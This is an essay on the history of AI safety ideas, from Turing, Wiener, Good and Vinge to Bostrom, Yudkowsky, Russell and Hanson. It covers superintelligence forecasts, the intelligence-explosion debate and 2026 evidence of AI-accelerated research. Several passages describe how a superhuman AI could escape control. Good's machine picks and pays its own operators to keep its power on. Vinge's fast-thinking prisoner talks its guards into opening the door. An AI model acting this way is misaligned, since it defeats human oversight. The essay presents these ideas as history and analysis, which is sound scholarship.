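# The early AI safety work of Nick Bostrom, Stuart Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky

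## The three researchers and the ideas they started from

AI safety is the study of how to build artificial intelligence (AI) that does what people intend without seriously harming them, even when its abilities exceed their own. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from three people who began separately in the 1990s. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish-born philosopher, wrote about superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. He also wrote about existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently and drastically loses its potential. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American, tried to work out how to design a "Friendly" AI, one that would reliably benefit humans however capable it became. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, worked on what it means for a machine to act rationally and on how to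 infer goals from behaviour.

The three started working on safety at different times. In his papers of the 1990s, Russell was mainly trying to define intelligence in a way that engineers could use, not to address safety. He first named a safety programme, "provably beneficial AI", in the mid-2010s, and built it partly from that earlier work.

### Where each of them stood in the mid-1990s

Bostrom's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a first degree at Gothenburg, from 1992 to 1994, in philosophy, mathematics, mathematical logic and artificial intelligence, followed by graduate study in philosophy and physics at Stockholm until 1996. He then studied general relativity and computational neuroscience at King's College London, and completed a doctorate in philosophy at the London School of Economics in 2000. His doctorate was about probability rather than AI. He encountered the debate about AI among the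 Extropians, an online community of transhumanists (people who hope to extend human lifespans and abilities through technology). Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* dates his arrival there to the 1990s.

Yudkowsky, born in 1979, argued on the Extropians' mailing list as a teenager and never went to university. He later recalled that when he read a page by the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge on how extrapolation breaks down once minds greater than human ones exist, he knew at once what his life's work would be. His first widely read essay, "Staring into the Singularity", appeared in 1996.

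Russell was older than the other two and had an established career to risk. In *Defining Intelligence*, a long interview, Russell (2017) describes writing a chess program at school in 1975, taking a physics degree, and moving to Stanford in 1982 for a doctorate in computer science. By 1994 he was a Berkeley professor and was finishing, with Peter Norvig, what became the standard AI textbook. He knew stories about machines getting out of control from *2001* and *Star Trek*, but they made little impression on him. He was, by his own account, "a pretty straightforward techno-optimist".

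### Four older warnings

The idea that machines might displace their makers was already old; Samuel Butler had published it in 1863. The mathematician Alan Turing, with Butler in mind, raised it again in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk for the BBC radio discussion programme *The '51 Society*. He argued that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers because they would not die and could sharpen each other's wits. He concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

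That claim is about the machines' ability and leaves open what they would do with control. Turing's tone was calm. In *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Wilks (2019) quotes another 1951 passage in which Turing supposes that people might keep the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but would still feel greatly humbled. According to *Mocking AI Panic*, Turing called the prospect "remote" though "not astronomically remote", and expected it, if it came at all, within the next millennium.

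Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), shifted the discussion from machines' abilities to their purposes. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what people have put into it. His counterexample was a checkers program that scored possible moves by weighting factors such as pieces gained and freedom of movement. Between games, it reviewed the record of past play and adjusted the weights to fit the games that had ended in wins. After ten to twenty hours of playing and training, it could beat its programmer.

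A machine like this may act much faster than its operator can understand what it is doing. Wiener imagined a bottle factory whose program aims at maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt on a stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. He also imagined a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country really wants, the machine may win on points even if the country does not survive. In the sentence that later writers on AI safety quote most, Wiener concluded that if people use a machine whose actions are too fast and irrevocable for them to interfere with, they had better make certain that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they truly want and not a "colorful imitation of it".

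Russell, who calls the article "quite inspiring", gives a shortened version of this sentence that omits the condition about interference. The condition matters because a wrong purpose is a grave danger only when operators can't stop the machine. If they can stop it at leisure, they lose some bottles. Wiener expected them to fail because machines act too fast.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Turing during the war, explained how progress could become rapid and gave a further reason why the off switch might not help. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again, and the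 resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who repeat the argument often leave out the condition. They also tend to omit the paper's opening sentence, in which Good recommends building the machine early on the grounds that human survival depends on it. Most of the paper's technical content is a theory of how assemblies of brain cells produce thought, because Good expected the machine to use vast artificial neural circuits.

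The argument for an intelligence explosion is tidy, but it doesn't establish how much better each machine would be than the last or how long each design would take. Good filled that gap with guesses about cost. Good (1962), in *The Scientist Speculates*, supposed that the hard part was matching the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Matching a human baby would then take many times the expense, and matching "the baby Newton" a small percentage more. By 1965, Good estimated that an ultraintelligent machine might cost twice as much as one with an ordinary human-level mind. Nothing in the argument supports these figures, and the accompanying forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not arrive in the twentieth century was wrong.

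Good's remarks on control have held up better. Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of early ideas, in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, reprints Good's 1970 reply to the proposal that people keep control of the machine's power supply. Good wrote that the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and pick older ones who would not fear for their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. This safeguard fails because people come to depend on the machine's advice about who should control the power, not because of the machine's speed. Good concluded that people must watch the machine's "motivation", as they do with politicians. According to Barrat, Good wrote in an unpublished biographical note in 1998 that "survival" in that opening sentence should perhaps read "extinction", because international competition would prevent anyone from holding the machines back.

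The last of the four warnings reached Yudkowsky and Bostrom most directly. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, Vinge (1993) forecast that people would have the technical means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come through computers, networks, close links between people and computers, or biology. He borrowed the word "singularity" for the event, a point past which existing models of the future stop working.

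Vinge accepted Good's runaway but thought Good had not faced its consequences, since a machine of that kind would no more be a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He thought confinement would fail too, because a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the guards has nearly two years, for each minute of theirs, to think of "helpful advice" that happens to open the door. He also expected that any rules built into the machine's mind that were strict enough to be safe would make it less able than a rival without them, so competition would favour the dangerous version. Vinge allowed that the singularity might never come if single neurons compute far more than most people believed, because the hardware of 1992 could then have been ten orders of magnitude short of a brain.

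Burden and colleagues (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, call nearly everything before 2000 speculation, without a formal framework or observations to support it. They think it was reasonable of the astronomer Martin Rees to place Vinge at or beyond the "visionary fringe". Calling the work speculation seems right for the forecasts and the intelligence explosion, but it is less fair to Wiener, whose bottle factory example requires only a fast machine and an owner who has asked for the wrong thing, not a superhuman mind.

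### Agents, utility and reward

Defining "the wrong thing" requires a precise way to write down a purpose. Economists and control engineers had one, and Russell's textbook made it central to AI.

An *agent* is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. A *utility function* gives each possible outcome a number, higher for better. Since an action seldom has a certain result, the agent weighs each outcome's utility by its probability and adds these up. The total is the action's *expected utility*:

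EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here *a* is the action, *o* runs over the possible outcomes, P(o | a) is the probability of outcome *o* if the agent takes action *a*, and U(o) is the outcome's utility. A rational agent in this sense picks the action with the highest total.

A delivery robot, for example, might have two routes. The short one crosses a school yard and has a utility of 10 if all goes well, but there is a 5% chance that the robot will knock someone down, which the designer scores at −100. The long route is safe and has a utility of 6.

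- Short route: 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−100) = 4.5
- Long route: 1 × 6 = 6

The robot goes the long way round. Now suppose that the designer thought only about punctuality, so that a delivery counts 10 whether or not someone is injured. The short route now scores 10 against 6, and the robot drives through the school. This illustrates Wiener's point, because the robot has made no error of calculation and a better calculator would do the same. Even the careful designer's penalty provides less safety than it may seem, because the robot still weighs the risk of an accident against the benefit of the short route. Once the chance of an accident falls below about 3.6%, it takes the short route.

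A *reward function* is the version of this idea used in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. It gives a number to each state or step, and the agent tries to get the largest expected total. If the robot loses 1 point for every minute on the road and gains 20 on delivery, a ten-minute trip scores 10 and a fourteen-minute trip scores 6, the same figures as before.

Before this framework spread, Russell recalls, AI researchers mostly gave a machine a logical goal and asked for a plan guaranteed to reach it. That approach leaves no room for uncertainty or for trade-offs, such as the one between reaching a destination and surviving the trip. But no real machine can compute expected utility. Russell notes that programs cannot maximise utility even in chess, and he devoted much of his work in these years to finding a standard that a finite machine could meet. Burden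 and colleagues add that humans, the most generally intelligent creatures known, do not obviously maximise any utility function. Arguments about superintelligence that assume a perfect maximiser therefore rest on an idealisation, and almost every later idea of Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's raises the question of how much depends on it.

### AI after the expert systems

In the mid-1990s talk of superhuman machines sounded odd because the AI industry had just collapsed. In the 1980s companies had bought *expert systems*, programs that imitated a specialist by chaining together rules of the form "if these symptoms, then this disease, with this much certainty". Russell attributes their failure mainly to these rules. How strongly a stiff neck points to meningitis depends on whether there is an epidemic, or whether the patient has just been in a car crash, so a rule that runs from symptom to disease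 holds only in the circumstances for which someone tuned it. Engineers could adjust the certainties in a small set of rules until the answers came out right, but a system with many rules counted the same evidence more than once and gave its conclusions too much certainty.

From about 1988, funding and students dried up in what researchers called the "AI winter". At a dinner in 1993, Russell found that working on AI sounded to Wall Street people like working on cold fusion, because they believed AI had failed and no longer existed. The computer scientist Judea Pearl had already published the remedy in a 1988 book on Bayesian networks, which store probabilities in the more stable direction, from disease to symptom, and combine evidence correctly. Academic AI rebuilt itself on probability and decision theory, so the language of utility was available when Bostrom and Yudkowsky needed it.

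AI researchers who feared for their field's survival had little reason to discuss what its success would bring. Russell describes colleagues who would read Good's argument, agree that it sounded right, and go back to work. Russell has since campaigned on the subject, which may affect how he remembers this, but the written record fits his account. Muehlhauser's timeline, which covers 1863 to 1993 and is described there as incomplete, has thirteen entries, of which three belong to Good and four rest on plays, stories or novels. It also includes AI researchers. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that intelligent machines threaten human existence, but argued for rushing to build them anyway because a more competent culture could better survive asteroids and plagues. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, warned in 1984 about machines that misread their owners' goals, in an afterword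 to a science-fiction story by Vinge. A reader of the timeline objected that such a list selects for people who took the idea seriously. The objection is correct, and the people who said nothing could as easily have considered the idea and disbelieved it as neglected it.

### Dating the three bodies of work

Bostrom first wrote about the subject in a paper on how soon superintelligence might arrive, which he drafted in 1997 and published in 1998. He published his paper on existential risks in 2002 and the book *Superintelligence*, which collects and extends these arguments, in 2014. Yudkowsky began with his 1996 essay, co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, and published the first long design for a Friendly AI in 2001. Both were therefore writing about advanced AI before they had institutions or much of an academic audience. Burden and colleagues build their account of the 2000s mainly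 around these two.

Russell worked on rational agents in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and published the first papers on inferring a reward function from behaviour in 1998 and 2000. In 2014, Russell and the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek published a warning that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and "might also be the last", as quoted in *Mocking AI Panic*. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley followed in 2016.

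Although it would be wrong to read the later aim back into the earlier papers, it already seemed obvious to Russell in 1994 that machines smarter than people would raise a question of control. One could see this by imagining being a gorilla and asking whether one's ancestors should have produced humans. But gorillas did not design humans, so the comparison could not show what a designer might get wrong, and Russell admits that he did not then have a good understanding of "why exactly we would fail".

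## Superintelligence: what it is, when it would come and how fast

Good and Vinge had predicted that machines would overtake people and had guessed at dates. Bostrom tried to estimate one in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), which makes a case for expecting superhuman AI in the first third of the twenty-first century, or by about 2033. The paper's case has four parts, some of which have held up much better than others: an estimate of the brain's computing power, a projection of computer speeds, a guess about neuroscience, and a short argument that superintelligence would soon follow human-level AI.

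### Bostrom's definition

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes the best human minds in nearly every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. This excludes a chess program that beats every grandmaster, because it can do only one thing, and a machine that merely equals the best physicist at physics and the best diplomat at diplomacy.

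Under the definition, the intellect could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. It may or may not be conscious, so one can forecast superintelligence without a theory of consciousness.

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence excludes companies and the scientific community. They do things that no individual could, but Bostrom argues that they are not intellects and that in many fields they do much worse than a single brain. Nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community", for example. A company can appoint a spokesman, but on a hard problem it is still limited by what somebody on its staff can think. The exclusion mattered later because Bostrom's critics argued that most progress comes from communities and very little from single minds.

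Bostrom (1998) distinguished weak from strong superintelligence in *FAQ*, a set of answers written for a mailing list. A weak superintelligence is a human-like mind that runs faster. A human brain copied into a computer and run at a thousand times its natural speed would do a year's thinking in under nine hours. A strong superintelligence is also better in quality. Bostrom gave the example of a dog's brain, which would not become equivalent to a human one at any speed. He conceded that the distinction might not be clear-cut, because a thousand years of work by a competent physicist might add up to one of Einstein's insights, in which case speed alone would be enough to produce it.

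### The forecast of 1997

To estimate the brain's computing power, Bostrom counted the signals that pass between its cells:

10¹¹ neurons × 5 × 10³ synapses each × 100 signals a second × 5 bits = 2.5 × 10¹⁷

He rounded this to 10¹⁷ operations a second and treated it as close to a maximum, because the brain seems to have a lot of redundancy. Large groups of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise.

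Moravec had reached a lower figure by a different method. Both the retina and robot-vision programs pick out edges in an image, so Moravec used the programs to estimate how much computing the retina's job takes, then scaled that up to the whole brain. This gave 10¹⁴ operations a second, or about a thousand for each neuron. Bostrom saw no reason to think the rest of the brain was less redundant than the retina, since evolution had probably optimised a low-level task like seeing edges more thoroughly than abstract thought. But for Moravec's figure to be enough, engineers would have to replace whole blocks of a thousand neurons with something that did the same work with less computation.

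The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. Bostrom assumed that speeds would keep doubling every 12 or 18 months, a trend known as Moore's law. The number of doublings needed is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the required speed to the 1997 speed.

| Estimate of the brain's speed | Doublings needed | Date if speed doubles every 12 months | Date if speed doubles every 18 months |
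|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ (Moravec) | about 6 | early 2004 | early 2007 |
| 2.5 × 10¹⁷ (Bostrom, unrounded) | about 17.4 | 2015 | around the start of 2024 |

Bostrom gave the ranges as 2004 to 2008 and 2015 to 2024. He allowed up to ten more years for such machines to reach AI researchers, since the fastest computers usually go to other users. The American government, for instance, had ordered a $94 million machine for nuclear weapons work.

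With growth this fast, the date moves back by only three to five years if the brain's true computing power is ten times higher than estimated. The forecast depends much more on whether computing power keeps doubling at this rate, and Bostrom thought Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years. By his own standard, the dates for the higher estimate are too far off to extrapolate with confidence.

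He looked to neuroscience for the software. He doubted that anyone would reach superintelligence by the method of Cyc, a project whose staff had spent more than a decade entering facts and rules by hand. He wanted an artificial neural network that would learn as a child does, from cameras, microphones, robot limbs and conversation with adults. Its builders would need to know the wiring that a newborn's brain starts with and the brain's learning rules, which he thought might number only two or three.

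If that wiring turned out to be enormously complicated, the plan would fail, but Bostrom cited evidence that it was not. When experimenters routed visual signals into the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, that region became sensitive to visual features. In people who lost their sight early in life, the visual cortex can process touch when they read Braille. The cortex therefore looked like a general-purpose learner, and neuroscientists might not need to learn much about its inborn structure. Bostrom's "wild guess" was that they would know enough by 2012, about fifteen years later.

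### How the forecast has held up

Bostrom added four postscripts. In 2000 he reported that hardware was running slightly ahead of schedule, since IBM expected to have Blue Gene, a machine capable of more than 10¹⁵ operations a second, by about 2005. In October 2005 the fastest computer was IBM's Blue Gene/L, at 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about a quarter of the expected speed but enough to pass Moravec's estimate. He also mentioned a new Swiss project to simulate brain tissue in fine detail. Simulating a whole brain at that level of detail would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, a hundred times his original maximum. He noted no dramatic breakthrough in general AI.

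In the last and most important postscript, from March 2008, Bostrom explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately and had not meant to deny that there was also a case against. Taking everything into account, he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%. Readers had some reason to take the abstract as a prediction, but the original conclusion had used the word "likely" only about hardware.

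Bostrom's hardware dates were good. Supercomputers passed his lower figure within the range he gave. The American supercomputer Summit passed 10¹⁷ operations per second in 2018 and Japan's Fugaku passed the unrounded figure in 2020, also within his range, although an arithmetic operation on a benchmark is not quite the same as a bit crossing a synapse.

The software forecast was wrong about where the method would come from, because neuroscientists did not provide it in 2012 or later. Backpropagation, the standard way to train a neural network, works backwards from the errors in the output and adjusts each connection to reduce them. Bostrom wrote that it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but scaled badly. It also needed someone to specify the correct output, which seemed impractical outside narrow tasks. Engineers now use backpropagation to train language models with many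 billions of connections. They solved the second problem by having the network predict the next word of a text, so the text supplies the correct answer. Bostrom was right, though, to prefer learning to hand-entered knowledge and to think that a few general rules with a great deal of input could achieve a lot.

His success with hardware is also limited evidence about when AI would arrive. Machines that could perform Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations a second existed by 2005, and human-level AI did not follow. Yudkowsky objected to such calculations in a December 2008 comment, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He granted that Moravec, writing in 1988, had predicted the computing power of 2008 more or less correctly. But he suspected that evolution had designed the brain so poorly that a mind of roughly human ability could run on a desktop computer, perhaps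 even one from 1996. He called this a rough guess with no real numbers behind it. If it is right, sufficient hardware already existed when Bostrom was writing, and the date of AI depends on when somebody finds the right program.

### The argument for an intelligence explosion

Bostrom expected superintelligence soon after human-level AI for the reason that Good had given, that AIs would help to build better AIs. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

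1. People will build an AI that does AI research about as well as they do.
2. That AI, or many copies of it, will design a better AI.
3. The better AI will also be better at designing AI.
4. Each improvement will lead, on average, to more than one further improvement of the same size.
5. Nothing outside the loop, such as a shortage of chips or the time that experiments take, will hold it to the old pace.

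To support the first premise, Bostrom argued that every step towards human-level AI brings practical benefits. Companies want better software, armies want better weapons, and there is no natural point at which opponents could stop development. He thought people would probably build superior machines even without a guarantee that the machines would be harmless.

He also gave reasons to expect rapid progress that do not depend on clever redesign. If hardware speed doubled every 18 months, the same AI program would think twice as fast after each upgrade. This would eventually produce a weak superintelligence, but a thousandfold gain would take fifteen years, which is too slow to be called an explosion. His stronger point was that when one AI masters a field, others can load its program or its "synaptic weight-matrix" and perform at the same level without repeating the training. AI companies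 now do this routinely when they run many copies of one trained network. However, Bostrom said almost nothing to show that improvements would keep leading to more improvements.

Yudkowsky tried to fill this gap with the idea of a seed AI. In a 1999 mailing-list message, he defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its architecture. It would redesign itself to be more intelligent, then use the new intelligence to redesign itself again. He expected this to continue until the AI reached the limits of the available hardware or became clever enough to invent nanotechnology, with which it could build more hardware. (Whether an AI would keep the same goals through such changes is a separate problem.) He chose seed AI as the route to smarter-than-human intelligence in *The Plan to Singularity*, a strategy document last revised in April 2001.

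His design appeared the same year in *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, published by the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky's *Milestones for GISAI* (2001) set modest early goals, which were to get the parts working in isolation and then have them produce a single "choreographed" thought, with every step arranged in advance by the programmers. He expected most of the work to go into general intelligence, which people would have to build before the AI could start improving itself. In his message *Re: AI: This is how we do it* (2002), he guessed that general intelligence would take 80% of the effort of building a seed AI, with 10% going into self-improvement and 10% into making it Friendly.

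Yudkowsky gave his fullest argument for the self-improvement loop in the 2008 debate. He wrote that whatever does the designing had so far stayed almost unchanged while its products improved. Natural selection produced cats, which did not redesign natural selection. A modern scientist's brain has the same structure as an early farmer's, even though human brains have produced science. He argued that a seed AI would be the first designer to work on its own design.

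He illustrated the difference with an investment. A bond that pays $10 a year, all of which the owner spends, yields $10, then $20, then $30 in total. The return after *t* years is y = m × t, where *m* is the yearly payment. If the owner instead uses each payment to buy more bonds, the rate of growth depends on the amount already there:

dy/dt = m × y, so that y grows in proportion to e^(mt)

Here *m* is the interest rate, and the sum grows exponentially. Yudkowsky offered equations like this as a reason not to extend past trends into a future that contains a new feedback loop. He did not think they could describe a real AI.

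Feedback produces an explosion only if it is strong enough. Suppose each improvement leads to *k* further improvements of the same size. If *k* is 0.5, the improvements add up to twice the first one, and then progress stops. If *k* is 0.9, they add up to ten times the first. If *k* is 1.1, the fiftieth round is over a hundred times as large as the first, and growth continues. Yudkowsky borrowed *k* from nuclear physics, where a chain reaction dies out if each neutron releases 0.9994 others and grows if it releases 1.0006. He concluded that a self-improving AI should either "flatline or FOOM", because moderate growth would require exactly the right degree of diminishing returns. "Foom" means leaving everyone else far behind within weeks or hours.

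Yudkowsky gave two examples of self-improvement that soon stops. A compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, can optimize itself, but it gets perhaps 50% faster the first time and gains nothing afterwards. Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, revised some of its own rules of thumb, used the better rules to make a few more revisions, and then stopped improving.

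The model has two weaknesses. First, it leaves out time. At a *k* of 1.1, fifty rounds take fifty years if each round lasts a year. Second, it holds *k* constant, though *k* could change. If *k* starts at 1.5 and falls by 0.1 each round as the easy improvements run out, the total levels off at about 27 times the first improvement. This outcome lies between a flatline and a foom, and it doesn't require a delicately balanced *k*.

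Yudkowsky used evidence from evolution to answer the argument about diminishing returns. Natural selection has no insight, and he took its pressure on the human line to be roughly constant, yet progress from early hominids to modern humans did not slow down. Human brains are only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and they did not need a hundred times a chimpanzee's computing power. This is evidence that better minds can be close in design to existing ones. But Yudkowsky suggested that selection for intelligence may have intensified over the last few million years, which would make steady progress compatible with diminishing returns. He also acknowledged that deliberate design might run into diminishing returns where blind evolution did not.

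### Hanson's case against a single runaway AI

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, doubted that one machine or one small team would get far ahead of the rest of the world. But he was not defending gradual change. According to Yudkowsky, Hanson thought the next great innovation could make the whole economy double in size every month.

Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that plans to use its tools to improve its tools, in secret, until it can take over most industries. An investor would ask why this should work. The closest real case he knew of was the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team had demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. They had a long lead on the most powerful invention of the century and a plan to use it to improve their own work.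 But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed.

Hanson argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He later compared minds to cities, which work well because of countless details that depend on one another. Nobody expects a brilliant theory of cities to lead in one leap to a design that makes New York obsolete, and he expected minds to improve gradually for the same reason.

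The comparison with Engelbart astonished Yudkowsky. He argued that the mouse and screen did not change how the brains of Engelbart's team worked, so the team's inventions only weakly improved its ability to invent. A machine that found a better way to store memories, however, could use it at once in its own thinking. This was Yudkowsky's best point, because it identifies a physical difference between the two cases, and none of Hanson's examples involved an inventor that could change how its own mind worked.

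Hanson's best argument tested Yudkowsky's theory against the record of economic growth. Yudkowsky had written that history speeds up when a change alters the process of design, as with sex in biology or science among humans. But the arrival of humans, of farming and of industry increased growth rates by similar amounts, although on Yudkowsky's theory the first should have mattered far more. Writing appeared around the same time as farming but can hardly have caused it, since few people could write and what they wrote did little to help farmers. Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was reading too much into the theory, and that he had not thought of farming as a major innovation. Hanson then asked why, if such changes had not caused past speed-ups, anyone should expect the next such change to cause one. He added that being able to rewrite oneself does not guarantee knowing how to do it usefully.

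Yudkowsky's general reply was that no past trend includes the self-improvement loop, so we cannot use past trends to predict what happens once it starts. But he relied on past trends himself when he argued from human evolution that returns do not diminish, even though he said natural selection also lacks the loop. Hanson had the stronger argument on this point. If history is a poor guide to self-improving machines, neither side can rely on it, and the size of *k* remains unknown until people have machines that can do AI research.

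The two also disagreed about Cyc. Hanson admired it because he thought that knowing a great deal might matter more than having the right architecture. Yudkowsky said that nearly all of its knowledge was fake because the system stored words without understanding them. Each was partly right. Typing facts into a database did not lead to general intelligence, but the systems that came closer to it learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

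### What the evidence of 2026 adds

Such machines now exist, and researchers have begun to measure their effect. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was accelerating research at the AI company Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers reviewed performance data on released and unreleased models, computing and staffing records and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace. They were confident that faster growth in the amount of computation spent on training did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

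The doubling is a rough estimate, which ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks and drops to 1.4 if one includes other laboratories' models. The tasks mostly have clear right answers, so progress on messier work may be slower. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how they separated AI's contribution from other causes. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the METR team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

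A doubling in overall progress implies a much larger effect on researchers' work, as Cotra (2026) works out step by step in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study.

- Better models come partly from more training compute and partly from better methods. If compute grows at its old rate, methods must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
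- Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of labour when computing power is fixed. Two to three times the progress then requires four to nine times the labour.
- Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the figure to perhaps ten.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate a roughly twelvefold speed-up from internal models. Cotra compares this to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. That is close to Bostrom's weak superintelligence, except that it applies to people working with machines.

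AI now contributes substantially to building better AI, so the feedback loop exists, and this greatly weakens Hanson's doubt that machines could make useful changes to their own kind. But if Cotra is right, a tenfold increase in effective labour has only doubled the pace of progress, because experiments need chips and ideas get harder to find. Labour must keep growing just to maintain that pace. Progress will accelerate further only if each generation of models adds more labour than is needed to offset the rising difficulty. Cotra thinks it could, and says that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

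The process also looks more like Bostrom's sketch than Yudkowsky's design. Current AIs help people train their successors rather than rewriting their own source code. Most of what a current model knows is in its trained connections, which nobody can read as a program. Each round of improvement therefore includes training runs and experiments, and takes much longer than a seed AI's edits would. So far the result is a moderate speed-up in a large organisation, which Yudkowsky thought would need a very lucky balance. However, he was describing an AI that no longer needs its programmers, and AI has not reached that stage.

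People who accept the current evidence still disagree about how long the loop can run. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion published on 27 November, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind considers a "software-only singularity", in which AIs keep finding better ways to use a fixed stock of chips and data. Progress would have to continue through many orders of magnitude before stalling, perhaps packing ten years of advances into six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to give this more than a 10 to 20% chance over the next three years, and gives 2040 as a median date for full automation. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, puts the chance above 50%. He thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027, and expects current weaknesses, such as the need for so much training data, to disappear quickly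 after that.

In terms of the earlier model, Erdil is saying that *k* may be above one today but fall below it before machines advance very far. A single year's doubling cannot rule that out. Bostrom's date of 2033 falls between the two forecasts. In 2008, when no AI was doing useful AI research, he thought superintelligence by 2033 was less likely than not. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who hosted the discussion, now expects superintelligence by 2030, as he explains in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026).

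## Whether a more intelligent machine would have better goals

The consequences of superintelligence will depend on what the machine is trying to achieve. Yudkowsky at first thought that nobody needed to settle this in advance, because a machine much cleverer than people would find out what is right and do it. He therefore thought it best to build one quickly. By the end of 2002 he believed that the machine he had been planning would have killed everyone. He changed his mind because of the idea that intelligence and goals are separate. Bostrom also came to rely on this idea.

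### "The Powers will be ethical"

Yudkowsky was seventeen when he announced "Staring into the Singularity" to a mailing list in November 1996. In the announcement, *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), he described the essay's advice as an "Interim Meaning Of Life": "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

Yudkowsky explained his reasons two weeks later, in a thread titled "Singularity-worship". He treated a mind as a system of goals, each with a justification. For example, someone crosses the room to get a tissue, and wants the tissue to stop an itch. If a tissue is already within reach, they have no reason to cross the room, so they drop that goal. The chain of reasons ends in goals that evolution or upbringing installed, such as avoiding itches, and evolution gave no justification for these. A mind that could question all its goals would notice the gap and look for a goal that justified itself.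 He thought such a goal would be the same for every mind, much as the first cause of the universe would be. He concluded that the "Powers", his word for superhuman minds, would be ethical.

This argument shows at most that a mind which questions its goals will find some of them unjustified, not that a self-justifying goal exists or that a machine which found one would give up its existing goals. Yudkowsky partly recognized the second gap, since he made his conclusion depend on whether the discovered goal could override the built-in ones.

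Yudkowsky (1998) tried to close that gap in *Singularity Analysis*, writing that "questions of morality are questions of truth", and that truths survive better than lies as a mind grows more intelligent. A merely imposed goal could be lost each time an AI redesigned itself, and once lost it would not come back. He gave an 85% chance that, past some point, goals with good reasons behind them were certain to win. The last of his sixteen reasons why superintelligences might leave people or their world alone was that they might keep arbitrary goals, perhaps ones that people had programmed. He called this "totally improbable and incredibly dangerous" and warned everyone not to try it, but three years later it was his research programme.

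He also had an argument for building superintelligence even if life might have no meaning. Yudkowsky, in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, reconstructed it from memory in 2008. If life is meaningless, all outcomes are worth zero, so that case drops out of the calculation:

EU(build) − EU(wait) = p × D + (1 − p) × 0 = p × D

Here *p* is the probability that life has meaning, and *D* is how much better it is to build the machine if life does have meaning. If *p* is above zero, only the sign of *D* matters, and he took *D* to be positive because the machine would discover what is right.

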